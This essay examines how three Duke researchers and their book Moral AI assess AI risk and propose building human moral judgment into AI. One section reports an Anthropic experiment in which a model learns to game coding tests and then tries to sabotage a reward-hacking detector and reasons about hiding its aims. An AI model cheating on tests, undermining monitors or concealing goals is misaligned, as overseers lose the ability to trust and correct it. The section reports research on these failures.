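# Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Jana Schaich Borg and Vincent Conitzer on AI safety and AI risk

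## The authors and their early answers about machines out of control

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Jana Schaich Borg and Vincent Conitzer began working together on the ethics of artificial intelligence at Duke University in North Carolina. Sinnott-Armstrong is a philosopher, Schaich Borg a neuroscientist and data scientist, and Conitzer a computer scientist who specialises in game theory. Their book for general readers, *Moral AI And How We Get There* (2024), covers safety, privacy, fairness and responsibility in turn, and its second chapter is titled "Can AI be safe?" In the introduction they warn against both underestimating and overestimating the dangers of AI, and say that people can typically build and use it safely if they address the moral issues thoughtfully. The strength of this claim depends on which dangers they mean and how likely they think each one is. They had begun to answer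 those questions several years before the book, in talks and interviews about a research project they call "moral AI".

Sinnott-Armstrong holds a chair in practical ethics at Duke, with appointments in philosophy, psychology and neuroscience, and law, according to CuriosityU's *Are the Machines Taking Over?*, the description of a class he taught. He came to AI from moral psychology, after a couple of decades studying how people reach moral judgments. He had also sat on hospital ethics committees, whose members, he says, reach a consensus with no way of knowing whether it is right. Schaich Borg studies empathy and violence. In one line of experiments, she found that a rat will give up something it cares about to stop another rat from getting a shock. Conitzer was a professor of computer science, economics and philosophy at Duke when the collaboration took shape. His field is game theory, the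 study of decisions in which several parties with different aims affect one another's results.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer started the conversation, and Schaich Borg joined when she arrived at Duke. It grew into a research group of undergraduates, graduate students in business and computer science, philosophy postdocs and other faculty. In the book's preface, the three thank two Duke programmes, the National Science Foundation, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI for financial support. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, and OpenAI is the company behind ChatGPT. The three also say that none of the funders is responsible for the book's content.

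Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that is at least as good as humans at almost every cognitive task, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every such task. The book notes that people often use the two terms almost interchangeably, especially if they expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An accident is unintended harm caused by a system's errors or people's overreliance on it. For example, Joshua Brown died in May 2016 when his Tesla, driving on Autopilot, failed to distinguish a white truck from the bright sky. Misuse is using AI to cause harm on purpose, such as by fabricating a video to discredit a candidate for office. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that affect them. It could begin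 with an accident or with misuse, and it would not necessarily end in extinction.

### Morality as a safeguard

Sinnott-Armstrong connected the project to catastrophe early on. In October 2016 he led a discussion at Duke, funded by the Future of Life Institute, that covered, among other topics, how to program AI so that it would not eliminate the human race. The Duke Chronicle's *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong discusses artificial intelligence and morality* (2016) describes the application his team was developing. It would show people moral scenarios, observe which features they treat as relevant, and then test how those features interact in more complex cases. He wanted AI that "mimics human morality to avoid doomsdays", and he also wanted to learn more about how people think morally. Much of the discussion was about more immediate issues, such as criminal justice and self-driving cars. He firmly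 believed that the United States should outlaw any self-driving car that favours the driver over pedestrians.

Katrien Devolder interviewed Sinnott-Armstrong on video for the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics while he was a visiting fellow at Oxford. The announcement, Practical Ethics' *Video Series*, describes his plan for a computer system and a phone app to improve moral judgment, and lists three worries for him to address: that a moral AI would make people morally lazy, that somebody would abuse it, and that it could take over the world. It doesn't include his answers. The announcement is undated, but the order of the series places the video between late 2015 and September 2016, shortly before the Duke talk. Devolder's first interview, listed in Practical Ethics' *Youtube interview*, dealt with airstrikes in Syria after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Sinnott-Armstrong's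 comes before one with the philosopher Carissa Véliz in Practical Ethics' *Katrien Devolder Interview*, and the blog's Practical Ethics index places the Véliz post in September 2016.

### Three answers about HAL

The fullest early statement of all three researchers' views comes from interviews with the journalist Richard Sergay. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which published the transcript, was also funding the research, so the setting was friendly, though Sergay pressed each of them on what could go wrong. The transcript is undated. The foundation's web pages for the *Machine Morality* (2021) podcast and the *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Us Be More Moral?* (2021) video are dated July and August 2021, but the podcast itself, an episode of Stories of Impact (2020), came out on 23 September 2020. Sergay must have recorded the interviews before then, more than two years before ChatGPT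 was released.

He asked Sinnott-Armstrong whether the group was building a HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew. (In the other two interviews the transcript has "hell", almost certainly a mishearing of the same name.)

Sinnott-Armstrong said no, but he also questioned whether Dave, the astronaut whom HAL defies, should be trusted. In his view, the computer should not go against Dave's judgment if almost everyone else would share it. But if Dave is out for himself at everyone else's expense, "maybe we want HAL to stop him." The machine should follow human morality in general rather than any particular individual, and human interests should override its own interest in staying switched on when the two conflict. This would give a machine more authority than his group's tool had, since that tool was being developed only to give advice, and elsewhere in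 the interview he insisted that a human makes the final decision. A machine that stops Dave has authority over at least one of the people who might want to turn it off, and somebody has to judge correctly whether Dave is acting selfishly.

His main worry was that a computer would be given the wrong morality. If programmers told it simply to minimise harm in the world, he said, "the answer is kill all humans", because with nobody around there would be a lot less harm. He thought the right morality was what people would judge if they were free of ignorance, confusion and the biases they themselves reject, which philosophers would call an idealised moral judgment. It can differ from place to place, so North Carolina's corrected judgments need not match California's. He said he was not sure what the downsides would be if that kind of morality were built in.

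Schaich Borg saw no downside if the group fully achieved its goal, but she was sure there would be unintended consequences on the way. The first she named was that unanticipated biases or flaws in the data would get built into the algorithm. Sinnott-Armstrong disagreed, having told Sergay that computers do not have biases and that a system cannot be biased if nobody enters a person's race into the dataset. She was right, and the book later supported her view. Its introduction describes a medical system that put White patients ahead of equally ill Black patients because of bias in its training data. She also feared that people who rely too much on such a system would lose "their own moral strength" and stop checking it, which would matter most when the machine made a mistake. She saw a big risk in the opposite direction too, that someone with a strong moral conviction may find it very hard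 to take in a machine's advice to reconsider, so the advice would help nobody. None of these risks involves a machine with its own goals. When asked whether the system could take on a life of its own, she said that the one they were building could not, but left open whether someone else might build one that could.

Conitzer treated HAL as a separate subject. Some people worry that humanity will one day build systems vastly more intelligent than itself, will be unable to shut them off, and will lose the world to them. He thought it fine for some people to be concerned about that, and worth thinking about, but it was not the focus of the group's research, and he believed most AI researchers agreed that superintelligence "isn't exactly on our doorstep." His reason was the narrowness of the systems of the day. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could not play chess at all,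 still less invent a variant with some red stones added for fun. He hedged the forecast, since progress had surprised him before, notably when IBM's Watson beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

That reason soon became outdated. By 2024 the three were describing, in their book, chatbots that perform many language tasks their creators never thought of, and they said the extent to which general AI already existed was debatable. Conitzer's answer when Sergay asked whether AI would replace the human brain has held up better. He said that the existential scenarios people worry about may not even require superintelligence. A system that understands the world less broadly than people do might still displace them "if we're not careful." The dangers he listed at the end of the interview were unemployment, autonomous weapons and large-scale surveillance.

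### The chess argument

Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg both offered a positive reason to think that a moral machine would stay moral, and his version is the fuller one. Sergay had asked whether such a machine could develop a morality of its own, separate from the human kind. In theory it could, Sinnott-Armstrong replied, but it was unlikely, and he explained why with chess. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs like this:

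1. Anyone who trains a machine learning system has to specify a goal, such as winning at Go.
2. Training then finds ways of reaching that goal.
3. A chess program whose goal is to checkmate the other side will not all of a sudden try to checkmate its own.
4. In the same way, a system whose goal is to mimic human moral judgment will not all of a sudden start following some other morality.
5. If it did drift, people would find out, because they can keep surveying human opinion, compare the results with the machine's judgments, and correct the machine.

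Schaich Borg gave a shorter version of the first four steps. She said that the goal of their system is to predict what a person would judge right or wrong, and that this goal will never change, although the system may reach its answers differently than people do.

The argument and the remark about killing all humans both assume that a machine will pursue the goal it is given. If so, whether the machine is safe or lethal depends on that goal, and nearly all the work is in choosing it. Some of this is plainly correct. Nobody has seen a chess engine change sides, and his reply is a fair answer to the worry that software will one day rebel for no reason.

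The problem arises between the third step and the fourth. The rules of chess define checkmate exactly, and a program can test any position against them, so the score used in training matches what the programmer wants. Morality has no such test, so the system is trained on a stand-in, in this case people's answers to survey questions, and a system can do well on a stand-in while missing what it stands for. Conitzer had described this problem to Sergay. Developers of speech recognition might aim for the fewest errors overall and end up with a product that works very well for the majority dialect and very poorly for a minority one.

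Even when the score is a good one, a system can learn a rule other than the intended one. Training selects for behaviour that scores well on the training cases, and more than one rule can produce that behaviour. A system that has learned "judge as people would on reflection" and a system that has learned "give the answer that the survey-takers will mark as correct" may agree on every example in the data but disagree on other cases. Conitzer anticipated this problem too, saying that more flexible systems will have to make moral decisions in settings where they have no examples of human judgment to go on.

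Schaich Borg's earlier research points to another difficulty, though she was describing people and did not apply it to machines. She had worked with clinical psychopaths and expected their moral judgment to be impaired, but found that in almost every situation they could tell her the right thing to do, "but they never did it". The leading explanation was that they say what they know they should in order to get what they want. Sinnott-Armstrong's fourth step aims to predict moral judgments, and a system that did so perfectly might still act against them if someone gave it the power to act.

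### What happens when a model learns to cheat

Experiments on large language models have since let researchers measure the gap between score and intention. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training or testing without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, a model that has to write code that passes a set of tests can make the program quit early in a way that the testing software wrongly records as success, instead of solving the problem.

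MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked what else a model learns when it learns to do this. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), they taught a pretrained language model about such tricks, in one version by training it further on documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well, on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be cheated. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point, its behaviour worsened on tests unrelated to passing code checks, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. When the researchers had it work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage a tool for catching reward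 hacking in 12 per cent of runs. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims.

Two further results bear on the chess argument. After the team gave the model ordinary safety training based on chat-style conversations, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In another version, the team told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The wider misbehaviour therefore came less from the cheating itself than from what the model had learned to associate with it. Nothing similar happens in chess, where a program that finds an unsporting way to win does not then behave worse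 in other games.

The researchers gave the model knowledge of the tricks and picked tasks with known loopholes, so the experiment's percentages show what can happen, not how often it happens in ordinary development. The team was also able to trace the model's behaviour to a cause in its training, and preventing the cheating prevented the rest of the misbehaviour. To that extent, the experiment supports Sinnott-Armstrong's second step, that what a system becomes depends on what its trainers reward. The fourth step does not follow from the second, because the trainers rewarded passing tests and got attempted sabotage as well.

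Sinnott-Armstrong's argument holds up best for the system he was building, a small model that predicts how people would judge a narrow class of cases, such as who should receive a kidney, and gives the prediction to a committee. Such a model takes no actions, and its worst failure is bad advice. For a general system that acts on its own, the argument depends mostly on the fifth step, testing and correction. He had expected computers to be "much more transparent and easier to fix" than a committee of humans with hidden biases. The Anthropic team caught the misbehaviour by testing and found remedies, which supports his view. But anyone who had tested their model only in conversation after the safety training would have concluded that it was sound. The model was also far from superintelligent, so Conitzer's warning about less capable systems applies to it more directly than his reassurance about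 distant superintelligent ones.

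## What the 2024 book says about the dangers, from accidents to extinction

Sergay had asked the three separately about runaway machines and about tools that people trust too much, but *Moral AI* treats both as safety issues. Schaich Borg and colleagues also include autonomous cars and weapons, deepfakes (fabricated pictures or videos of things that never happened), social media, robot surgeons, and the possibility that future AI will make people "lose control over our world or parts of it". This definition is wider than that of many AI safety researchers, who work mainly on preventing takeover or extinction and leave biased algorithms and false news to the neighbouring field of AI ethics. The wider definition isn't wrong, since, as *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out, researchers have reached no consensus on which topics count as AI safety, even though the field attracts grants and its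 leaders have growing influence with policymakers. Its drawback is that any conclusion about safety has to hold both for a car crash and for the end of human control, which differ enormously in how often they might happen and in whether anyone could recover from them.

The introduction describes pessimists, who want to stop or at least slow AI before it is too late, and optimists, who oppose any attempt to slow it. The authors say "both" attitudes are right. They go through eleven areas, from transport to the environment, and give good news and bad news for each. In transport, the good news is that Steve Mahan, who is blind, gets around Santa Clara, California, in an autonomous car, sometimes alone. The bad news is the crash that killed Joshua Brown. They then claim that people can "typically" build and use AI safely, provided they address the moral issues thoughtfully.

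### The fear of extinction

The fullest summary of Chapter 2, "Can AI be safe?" (pages 41–78), is by a Polish reviewer, Szczęch (2025), in *Sztuczna Inteligencja* ("Artificial Intelligence"). By his account, the chapter starts by claiming that AI, like other products of technology, carries risks, and then turns to the greatest fear, the theoretical possibility that AI will wipe out humanity. On page 45 the authors quote two opposed views. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", while the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In its review, *AI Ethics Getting to Moral AI*, Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, takes these quotations as a sign that the authors see the experts as deeply divided.

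The two remarks conflict less than they seem to, because Hawking was talking about what could happen and Ng about what deserves attention now. Mars could one day have too many people, but nobody needs to plan for that before anyone lives there. Ng's comparison holds only if full artificial intelligence is a long way off and people will have time to prepare once it comes closer. Hawking's warning doesn't depend on either condition, so if both are met, a person could accept both remarks.

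In chapter 1, the authors say that AGI clearly does not exist yet, but that some people think it could emerge in our lifetimes. That would be much sooner than the comparison to overpopulation on Mars suggests, but the authors are reporting other people's views and give no estimate of their own.

Extinction seems to take up a small part of the chapter. Szczęch gives it one of the eight sentences in his summary, and Ethics Unwrapped moves quickly from the two quotations to what it calls the "lesser perils". Neither reviewer reports an argument about how likely extinction is or how a system might cause it. Ethics Unwrapped does report the authors' view that competition will drive development whether or not the threat is real.

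The definition of AI in chapter 1 may have made AI takeover harder to discuss. The authors took the definition from a 2020 US law covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", and added that the systems must do so with sufficient reliability. The worry about takeover is largely about systems that end up pursuing something other than the objective people meant to give them. The definition does not rule out such systems, but it makes human control of the goal part of what AI is, and people disagree about whether humans will keep that control.

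It can also be hard to tell an early sign of danger from a malfunction. In the slides for *Moral AI*, a talk that shares the book's title, Conitzer presents what he calls a remarkable interaction and offers four readings of it: a subtle death threat, a perverse sense of humour, a ripoff, or an indication that the system doesn't know what it is doing. Someone who always assumes the first reading, or always the last, will misjudge some cases.

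### Errors and misplaced trust

Most of the dangers in the chapter already exist. AI tools often make mistakes, and people who rely on their advice can come to harm. Ethics Unwrapped adds that people trust these tools more than they should because the tools seem scientific.

Chapter 1 gives a small example of how a system can do its job and still cause trouble. An employee asks to see their manager's boss in order to complain about the manager. The scheduling software has everybody's free hours and a list of available rooms, and it picks the slot just before the manager's own meeting with the boss. The employee and the manager then run into each other in the hallway. A human scheduler might have seen this coming, but the software had no information about what the meetings were for or how people behave when somebody complains about them. The authors conclude that people need to limit the scope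 of such rule-based systems carefully and oversee them.

Oversight is harder when nobody can see how a system reached its answer. Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence partly because a risk assessment program rated him a high risk to the community. The program's algorithm is proprietary, so how it makes predictions is unclear, and critics argue that it is biased against groups he belonged to. The authors list the case under transparency, but it also illustrates overtrust, because the court gave weight to a score it had no good way to check.

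Speed is another obstacle. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell 998.5 points within a few minutes, which the authors attribute to automated trading systems caught in spirals of selling. Each program may have been following its rules correctly, but their reactions to one another caused the damage too quickly for people to step in.

The authors weigh these cases against benefits that are just as everyday. In 2015 IBM's Watson diagnosed a rare leukaemia that doctors had not pinpointed. The doctors said that they would have reached the same conclusion by going through the data by hand, but that speed is crucial in treating leukaemia. Automated financial advisers bring investment advice to people who could not previously afford it. Optimists about self-driving cars argue that the alternative to an imperfect machine is often a drunk human driver. This is a fair point, and probably the most important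 one about accidents, but single cases such as Mahan's trips and Brown's death cannot show whether autonomous cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

### Phishing, fake videos and network attacks

AI makes people more capable, including those who want to harm others. The chapter's examples are phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), financial scams, farms of automated accounts that pose as people, and deepfakes. None of these requires a clever AI with aims of its own. AI lets a fraudster write to far more people than before and can make each message more convincing.

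The introduction's example comes from Turkey's 2023 presidential race. Muharrem İnce withdrew after somebody posted a sex video on Facebook that he said was a deepfake. In the same race, a fake video showed a terrorist organisation supporting another candidate, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, and people who searched for his name on Google that day found the false story among the top suggestions. Software helped both to make the false story and to spread it. Automated news can also do good. The *Los Angeles Times* uses an algorithm called Quakebot to warn readers about earthquakes faster and more accurately than traditional reporting could.

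Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and Conitzer warn on page 74 that false information can "cause serious harms to many people". Ethics Unwrapped describes a later example from May 2025, involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had answered that no evidence supported claims of a genocide against white South Africans. The next day it began bringing up the claim approvingly, even when people asked about sport or knitting, and told users that it had instructions to accept the claim as real. The company blamed a rogue employee. Unlike someone who sends phishing messages, the person responsible had access to the system itself and could change what it told everyone at once.

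In the book's examples, AI helps a person deceive other people. A more capable model might carry out a whole break-in to a computer network by itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models' cyber abilities. If automated break-ins became cheap, many more people could attempt them. Defenders could use the same models to find their own weak points first, so the damage would depend partly on who got access earlier and who acted on what they found.

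### Weapons and social media

According to Szczęch's summary of the chapter, military AI has both defenders and critics for good reasons. It makes attacks more effective, with fewer accidental victims, but it may also make things easier for terrorists. In the introduction, the authors argue in its favor that soldiers make mistakes and commit atrocities out of intense emotion, ignorance or lack of sleep, none of which affect a machine. An AI-augmented robot can also reach a bomb in a tight spot and defuse it without risking anyone's life. As an example of the danger, the authors cite an anti-aircraft gun at Lohatlha in South Africa, which they say went out of control under AI direction, killing nine people and wounding fourteen.

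The argument that precise weapons cause fewer accidental victims is strongest for a single strike. If these weapons also make strikes cheaper and politically easier, an army may carry out more of them, and the total number of victims could rise even though each strike kills fewer bystanders. The weapons are also as accurate for anyone else who obtains them as they are for a careful army.

Social media companies use several kinds of AI to hold people's attention for as long as possible and show them advertisements. This danger doesn't fit neatly under accident or misuse, because the software works as intended and the company means no harm, but what is good for its advertising may be bad for the user. The book's best-known case was deliberate. Cambridge Analytica tried to sway the 2016 US presidential election with AI whose training data included personal details of as many as 87 million Facebook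 users, taken without their knowledge. The book also gives a beneficial example, a project called Have You Heard? that used AI to find the homeless young people likely to have the most influence among their peers, and so raised the number who got tested for HIV by 25 per cent. Both projects used AI to work out how to influence people, but they differed in their purpose and in whether anybody had agreed to it.

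### What "typically" can settle

"Typically" is a reasonable word for most of these dangers. People accept cars, medicines and power stations that occasionally kill if deaths are rare, the benefits are large and engineers learn from each failure. Brown's crash was terrible, but investigators, regulators and the company were still there afterwards, and the company could change its product.

The word "typically" is much less reassuring when the danger is extinction or a permanent loss of control. Suppose, for illustration, that AI carried an independent 1 per cent chance of an irreversible catastrophe each year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years would then be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 39 per cent over fifty years. Almost nobody would accept that risk, yet in any one of those years a person could truthfully say that people typically use AI safely. People also could not learn from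 the failure afterwards, which is how they made cars and medicines safer.

The authors could reply that their sentence applies only if people address the moral issues on the list thoughtfully, and that the list includes losing control of the world. On this reading, thoughtful attention would normally prevent that too. But this assumes an answer to the hardest question in the field, which is whether anyone knows how to keep control of systems more capable than their makers. Thoughtful people can fail at a technical problem. Szczęch also reports that the authors say in the book's conclusion that nobody can predict what harms AI will cause, though people should still try to assess the risks. That is sensible, but it fits poorly with any confident statement about what is typical.

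### What AI could not do in 2024

The book's calm may come partly from chapter 1, where the authors list what AI still lacked. According to Szczęch's account of pages 18 to 33, AI had no common sense and could usually handle only one kind of task. It could not make plans with many steps, move from a general plan to its details, or learn from a few examples. It did not understand emotions or social and cultural relations. It also dealt badly with the physical world and with changes of context, and people found some of what it did hard to interpret.

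Of these items, planning is now the most outdated. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described how Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved his program Bun, about 535,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in 11 days. AI systems were already becoming less limited to one kind of task in 2024, as the authors' remarks about chatbots show, though they noted that a chatbot could not drive a car.

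Common sense is harder to measure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Code can be checked, so a model's success at coding does not show that it would have foreseen the awkward meeting in the hallway.

The book's position on accidents and misuse did not depend on the list. The authors say that many of the ethical issues, though not all, arise as much with mundane AI as with human-level AI, and that most of their strategies do not require anyone to determine how intelligent a system is. A deepfake can ruin a candidate whether or not the software that made it can plan. The list matters a great deal for loss of control, because a system that cannot make or carry out a long plan is unlikely to take over anything. The book's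 last line allows that this could change: AI "is just along for the ride—for now." An agent that rewrites a large program in days, with one person supervising, already has a more active role than that.

### Reviewers and the wider argument

Szczęch's main complaint about chapter 2 is that it never clearly answers the question in its title. He answers on the authors' behalf that AI, like any tool, can do much good and much harm, and that for now everything depends on its users, since AI cannot judge its own actions morally. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi found an answer in the book as a whole. In her jacket endorsement, she credits Schaich Borg and colleagues with the view "yes, but it is up to us", though her question was whether people can build and use AI ethically, which is broader than whether it can be safe. On both readings the outcome depends on people, and neither reading gives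 a probability.

He also finds the book superficial. Some of his criticism is harsh for a short introduction aimed at general readers, and his charge that the authors never take up the questions they promise about the nature of AI is partly unfair, since his own summary of chapter 1 lists their views on what AI cannot do. A stronger objection is that they distinguish narrow AI, general AI and AGI in chapter 1 and then hardly use the distinction. This does no harm when they discuss phishing, but it matters for safety, which they define to include loss of control, because readers need to know which kind of system the reassurance covers. He adds that they often write about AI as if it were an autonomous agent, without separating what a tool does from what a person does with it, though that distinction was easier to insist on in 2024 than it is now.

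Ethics Unwrapped strongly recommends the book but finds the authors "slightly more sanguine" about apocalyptic dangers than its own writers are. The reviewers are not extreme pessimists themselves. In another post, *AI Ethics The Atomic Human*, they call it uncertain whether people have a duty to encourage AI development without limits, to restrain it, or to do something in between. Penguin's description of the audiobook, *Moral AI*, promises a "reassuring" guide, which makes the book sound more comforting than it is.

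The range of serious opinion had shifted by late 2026. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worries about reward hacking, in which models learn to game the grading instead of helping people. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

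*Moral AI* is much closer to Kapoor and his colleagues, both in the dangers it chooses and in its emphasis on what people and institutions do. But Kapoor's group gives a reason to expect the effects of AI to arrive more slowly than its capabilities, and the book's introduction makes no comparable argument about timing. Christiano could even accept its central sentence as written, because he could say that developers are not meeting the condition in the second half.

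## What the book says safety requires

Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and Conitzer offer two remedies for the dangers they describe. In chapter 6 they propose building human morality into AI, so that systems act more safely and in line with people's values. In chapter 7 they ask the people who make, sell and regulate AI to work differently. Neither remedy can replace the other, because a company might release a system with sound moral judgment before anyone has tested it properly, and even a very careful company might not know how to build such a system.

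### Why neither rules nor examples are enough

The obvious way to make a machine moral is to give it rules, and on page 165 the authors begin with the most famous ones, Isaac Asimov's laws for his fictional robots. A robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless that would break the first law, and protect itself unless that would break either of the first two. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg ask what such a robot should do if it can save the victim of an attack only by injuring the attacker, or if one person orders it to go to the United States and another orders it to go to the United Kingdom.

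Philosophers' principles do no better, because philosophers disagree about them. A person hiding a Jewish family from the Nazis should lie if consequences decide what is right, but not if lying is always wrong. Programmers could add exceptions, but the authors say the number needed seems endless (p. 167). Duties can also conflict, as when a surgeon has two patients who both need the only available kidney, and a list of duties does not rank the surgeon's duty to one patient against the duty to the other.

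Instead of following rules, a system could learn from cases. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg sketch how this might work. Perhaps 1,000 people each describe 100 moral problems in their own words, say which option is wrong, and then judge 100 problems that others wrote. The system looks for patterns in nine-tenths of the material and tries to predict the answers in the rest. Nobody has to choose a moral theory first. Ethics Unwrapped lists the drawbacks given on page 169 of the book: the data may be too thin or of the wrong kind, they may leave out details that a person on the spot would consider, some people's moral views are repugnant to others, and the system would have trouble explaining its conclusions.

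The worry about scarce data has held up least well. In *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, Schaich Borg herself cites Delphi, an AI system whose answers to ethical questions human raters found acceptable 92 per cent of the time. The problem with explanations remains, and is serious in hospitals and courts, where people deserve to know why a decision went against them.

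### Who gets the kidney

The authors therefore combine the two approaches, and their test case is kidney transplants. Roughly 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney. A surgeon told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg about being woken at 3 a.m. with news that a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose a recipient and no time to read patients' charts, and he presumably liked some of his patients more than others. The authors want a program that could predict what he would decide if he were rested, informed and fair.

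The researchers first ask people open-ended questions about which features of a patient should influence the choice and which should not. They then remove vagueness and repetition from the answers and ask new people to check the list. In early surveys, the vast majority said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not count, and almost everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of success should. Respondents were divided over whether criminal records, mental health and dependents should count.

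Next, other people choose between two patients at a time, with some features favoring one patient and some favoring the other. The researchers use these choices instead of asking how much each feature matters, because people seem to be better at naming relevant features than at weighing them.

A model then works out the weights from the choices. In a common version, the log-odds that a person chooses patient A over patient B are a weighted sum of the differences between them:

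ln [P(A) / P(B)] = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

A model can turn a moral conflict into a prediction by weighting the features of each patient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's weights are 0.8 for each dependent and 0.2 for each year of waiting. Patient A has two dependents and has waited one year, while patient B has none and has waited seven. The difference between their scores is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4, which gives about a 60 per cent chance that this person would give A the kidney. But the model can go wrong if this person cares only whether a patient has any dependents. The second child then adds nothing, the difference falls to −0.4, and the prediction switches to B.

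The last and most ambitious step is to correct the model towards idealised moral judgment, free of ignorance, confusion and bias, because a model of people's actual choices would copy their mistakes. According to Szczęch, the authors propose on pages 181 to 183 to test what respondents know about transplants, fill the gaps and ask them to choose again. Any change in the answers shows how much ignorance had affected them. To detect confusion, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest describing patients by three, six or nine features and seeing whether a person's priorities shift. To reduce bias, they would leave out features such as race and watch for stand-ins such as postcodes.

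The idea has a precedent in law. The American judge Thurgood Marshall argued in the 1970s that people would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it, and researchers later tested his claim with surveys. The authors call their version "artificial improved democracy". They accept that it would make errors, but expect it to do better than systems that have no morality or that copy people's uncorrected judgments.

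### How well the models predict people

Sinnott-Armstrong told Sergay about an early demonstration at a computer science conference, where the team built a model from each visitor's choices and tried to predict further ones. He said it "worked better than chance but not as well as we would have hoped" and that the program was nowhere near ready for real use.

Later models did much better. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), Cousins, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 15 people who had compared patients on four features, and to each of 40 who had compared them on five. They trained each model on 70 per cent of a person's choices, and on average the models correctly predicted about 90 per cent of the rest in both groups. Standard logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum like the one above, did almost exactly as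 well.

The new models gave a better account of how people decide. One participant gave nearly the same weight to any number of dependents above zero, and considered the extra years of life a transplant would bring only if the patient had no dependents. The logistic model did not capture either pattern, yet it predicted this person's choices almost as well as the new model did, with 76 per cent accuracy against 78. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons as a person does, and the model's choices may differ from the person's in unusual cases.

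The same person may also judge the same case differently at different times. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to choose between hypothetical patients in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including the same six, which each appeared twice. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients to keep people from recognising the repeated cases. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same case changed 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, most often in cases with many trade-offs.

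This limits how accurate a model can be. If someone gives their less usual answer to a hard case one time in five, a model that ignores the date and the person's mood can match them at most four times in five on that case. Individual models made errors 16 percentage points more often for people whose answers and apparent priorities both shifted than for people who were steady in both. The true instability may be larger, because more than 800 others passed the attention checks but did not complete three sessions, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

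The instability creates a deeper problem for idealised judgment. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. A good model should ignore this change if they were tired, but follow it if they had worked out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues concede that choices alone cannot show which happened, and say that researchers need to collect people's reasons too.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) did ask for reasons when they interviewed 20 members of the American public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Ten used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum does not capture. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. Seventeen wanted hospitals to use AI cautiously, with significant human oversight. That is close to what Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and Conitzer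 want, since their program would only advise.

All three studies measured or explored the judgments people actually make. None tested whether correcting those judgments for ignorance, confusion and bias makes them better, which the method must do to justify the word "improved".

### Szczęch's objections

Szczęch thinks the plan for idealising judgment oversimplifies the problem. He argues that the wording and order of survey questions affect the answers, as does the way researchers present the missing facts. Another team might therefore get a different morality from the same public, and the result would depend heavily on local culture.

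Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg anticipated part of this. They note that people judge the same act differently on different days and under different wordings, and they propose measuring these effects and predicting what people would say if they had seen both versions. Shuffling, as in the kidney sessions, deals with order but not with the choice of facts. Somebody has to decide what an informed person should know about, for example, alcohol and kidney disease, and can influence the outcome with an accurate but selective summary. The authors could publish the material and let people with opposing views revise it, but Szczęch's point would still partly apply.

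He also objects that idealised judgment can be superior only if there is one true ethics. In his view, giving the kidney to patient A is neither better nor worse than giving it to patient B, and either is infinitely better than doing nothing. The authors have a good reply, which is that the method measures people's decisions against their own standards. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say explicitly that they don't assume moral judgments are universal or objectively correct. A surgeon who passes over a patient because of her race, while believing that race should not matter, has made a worse decision by his own standards, even though his choice still saves a life.

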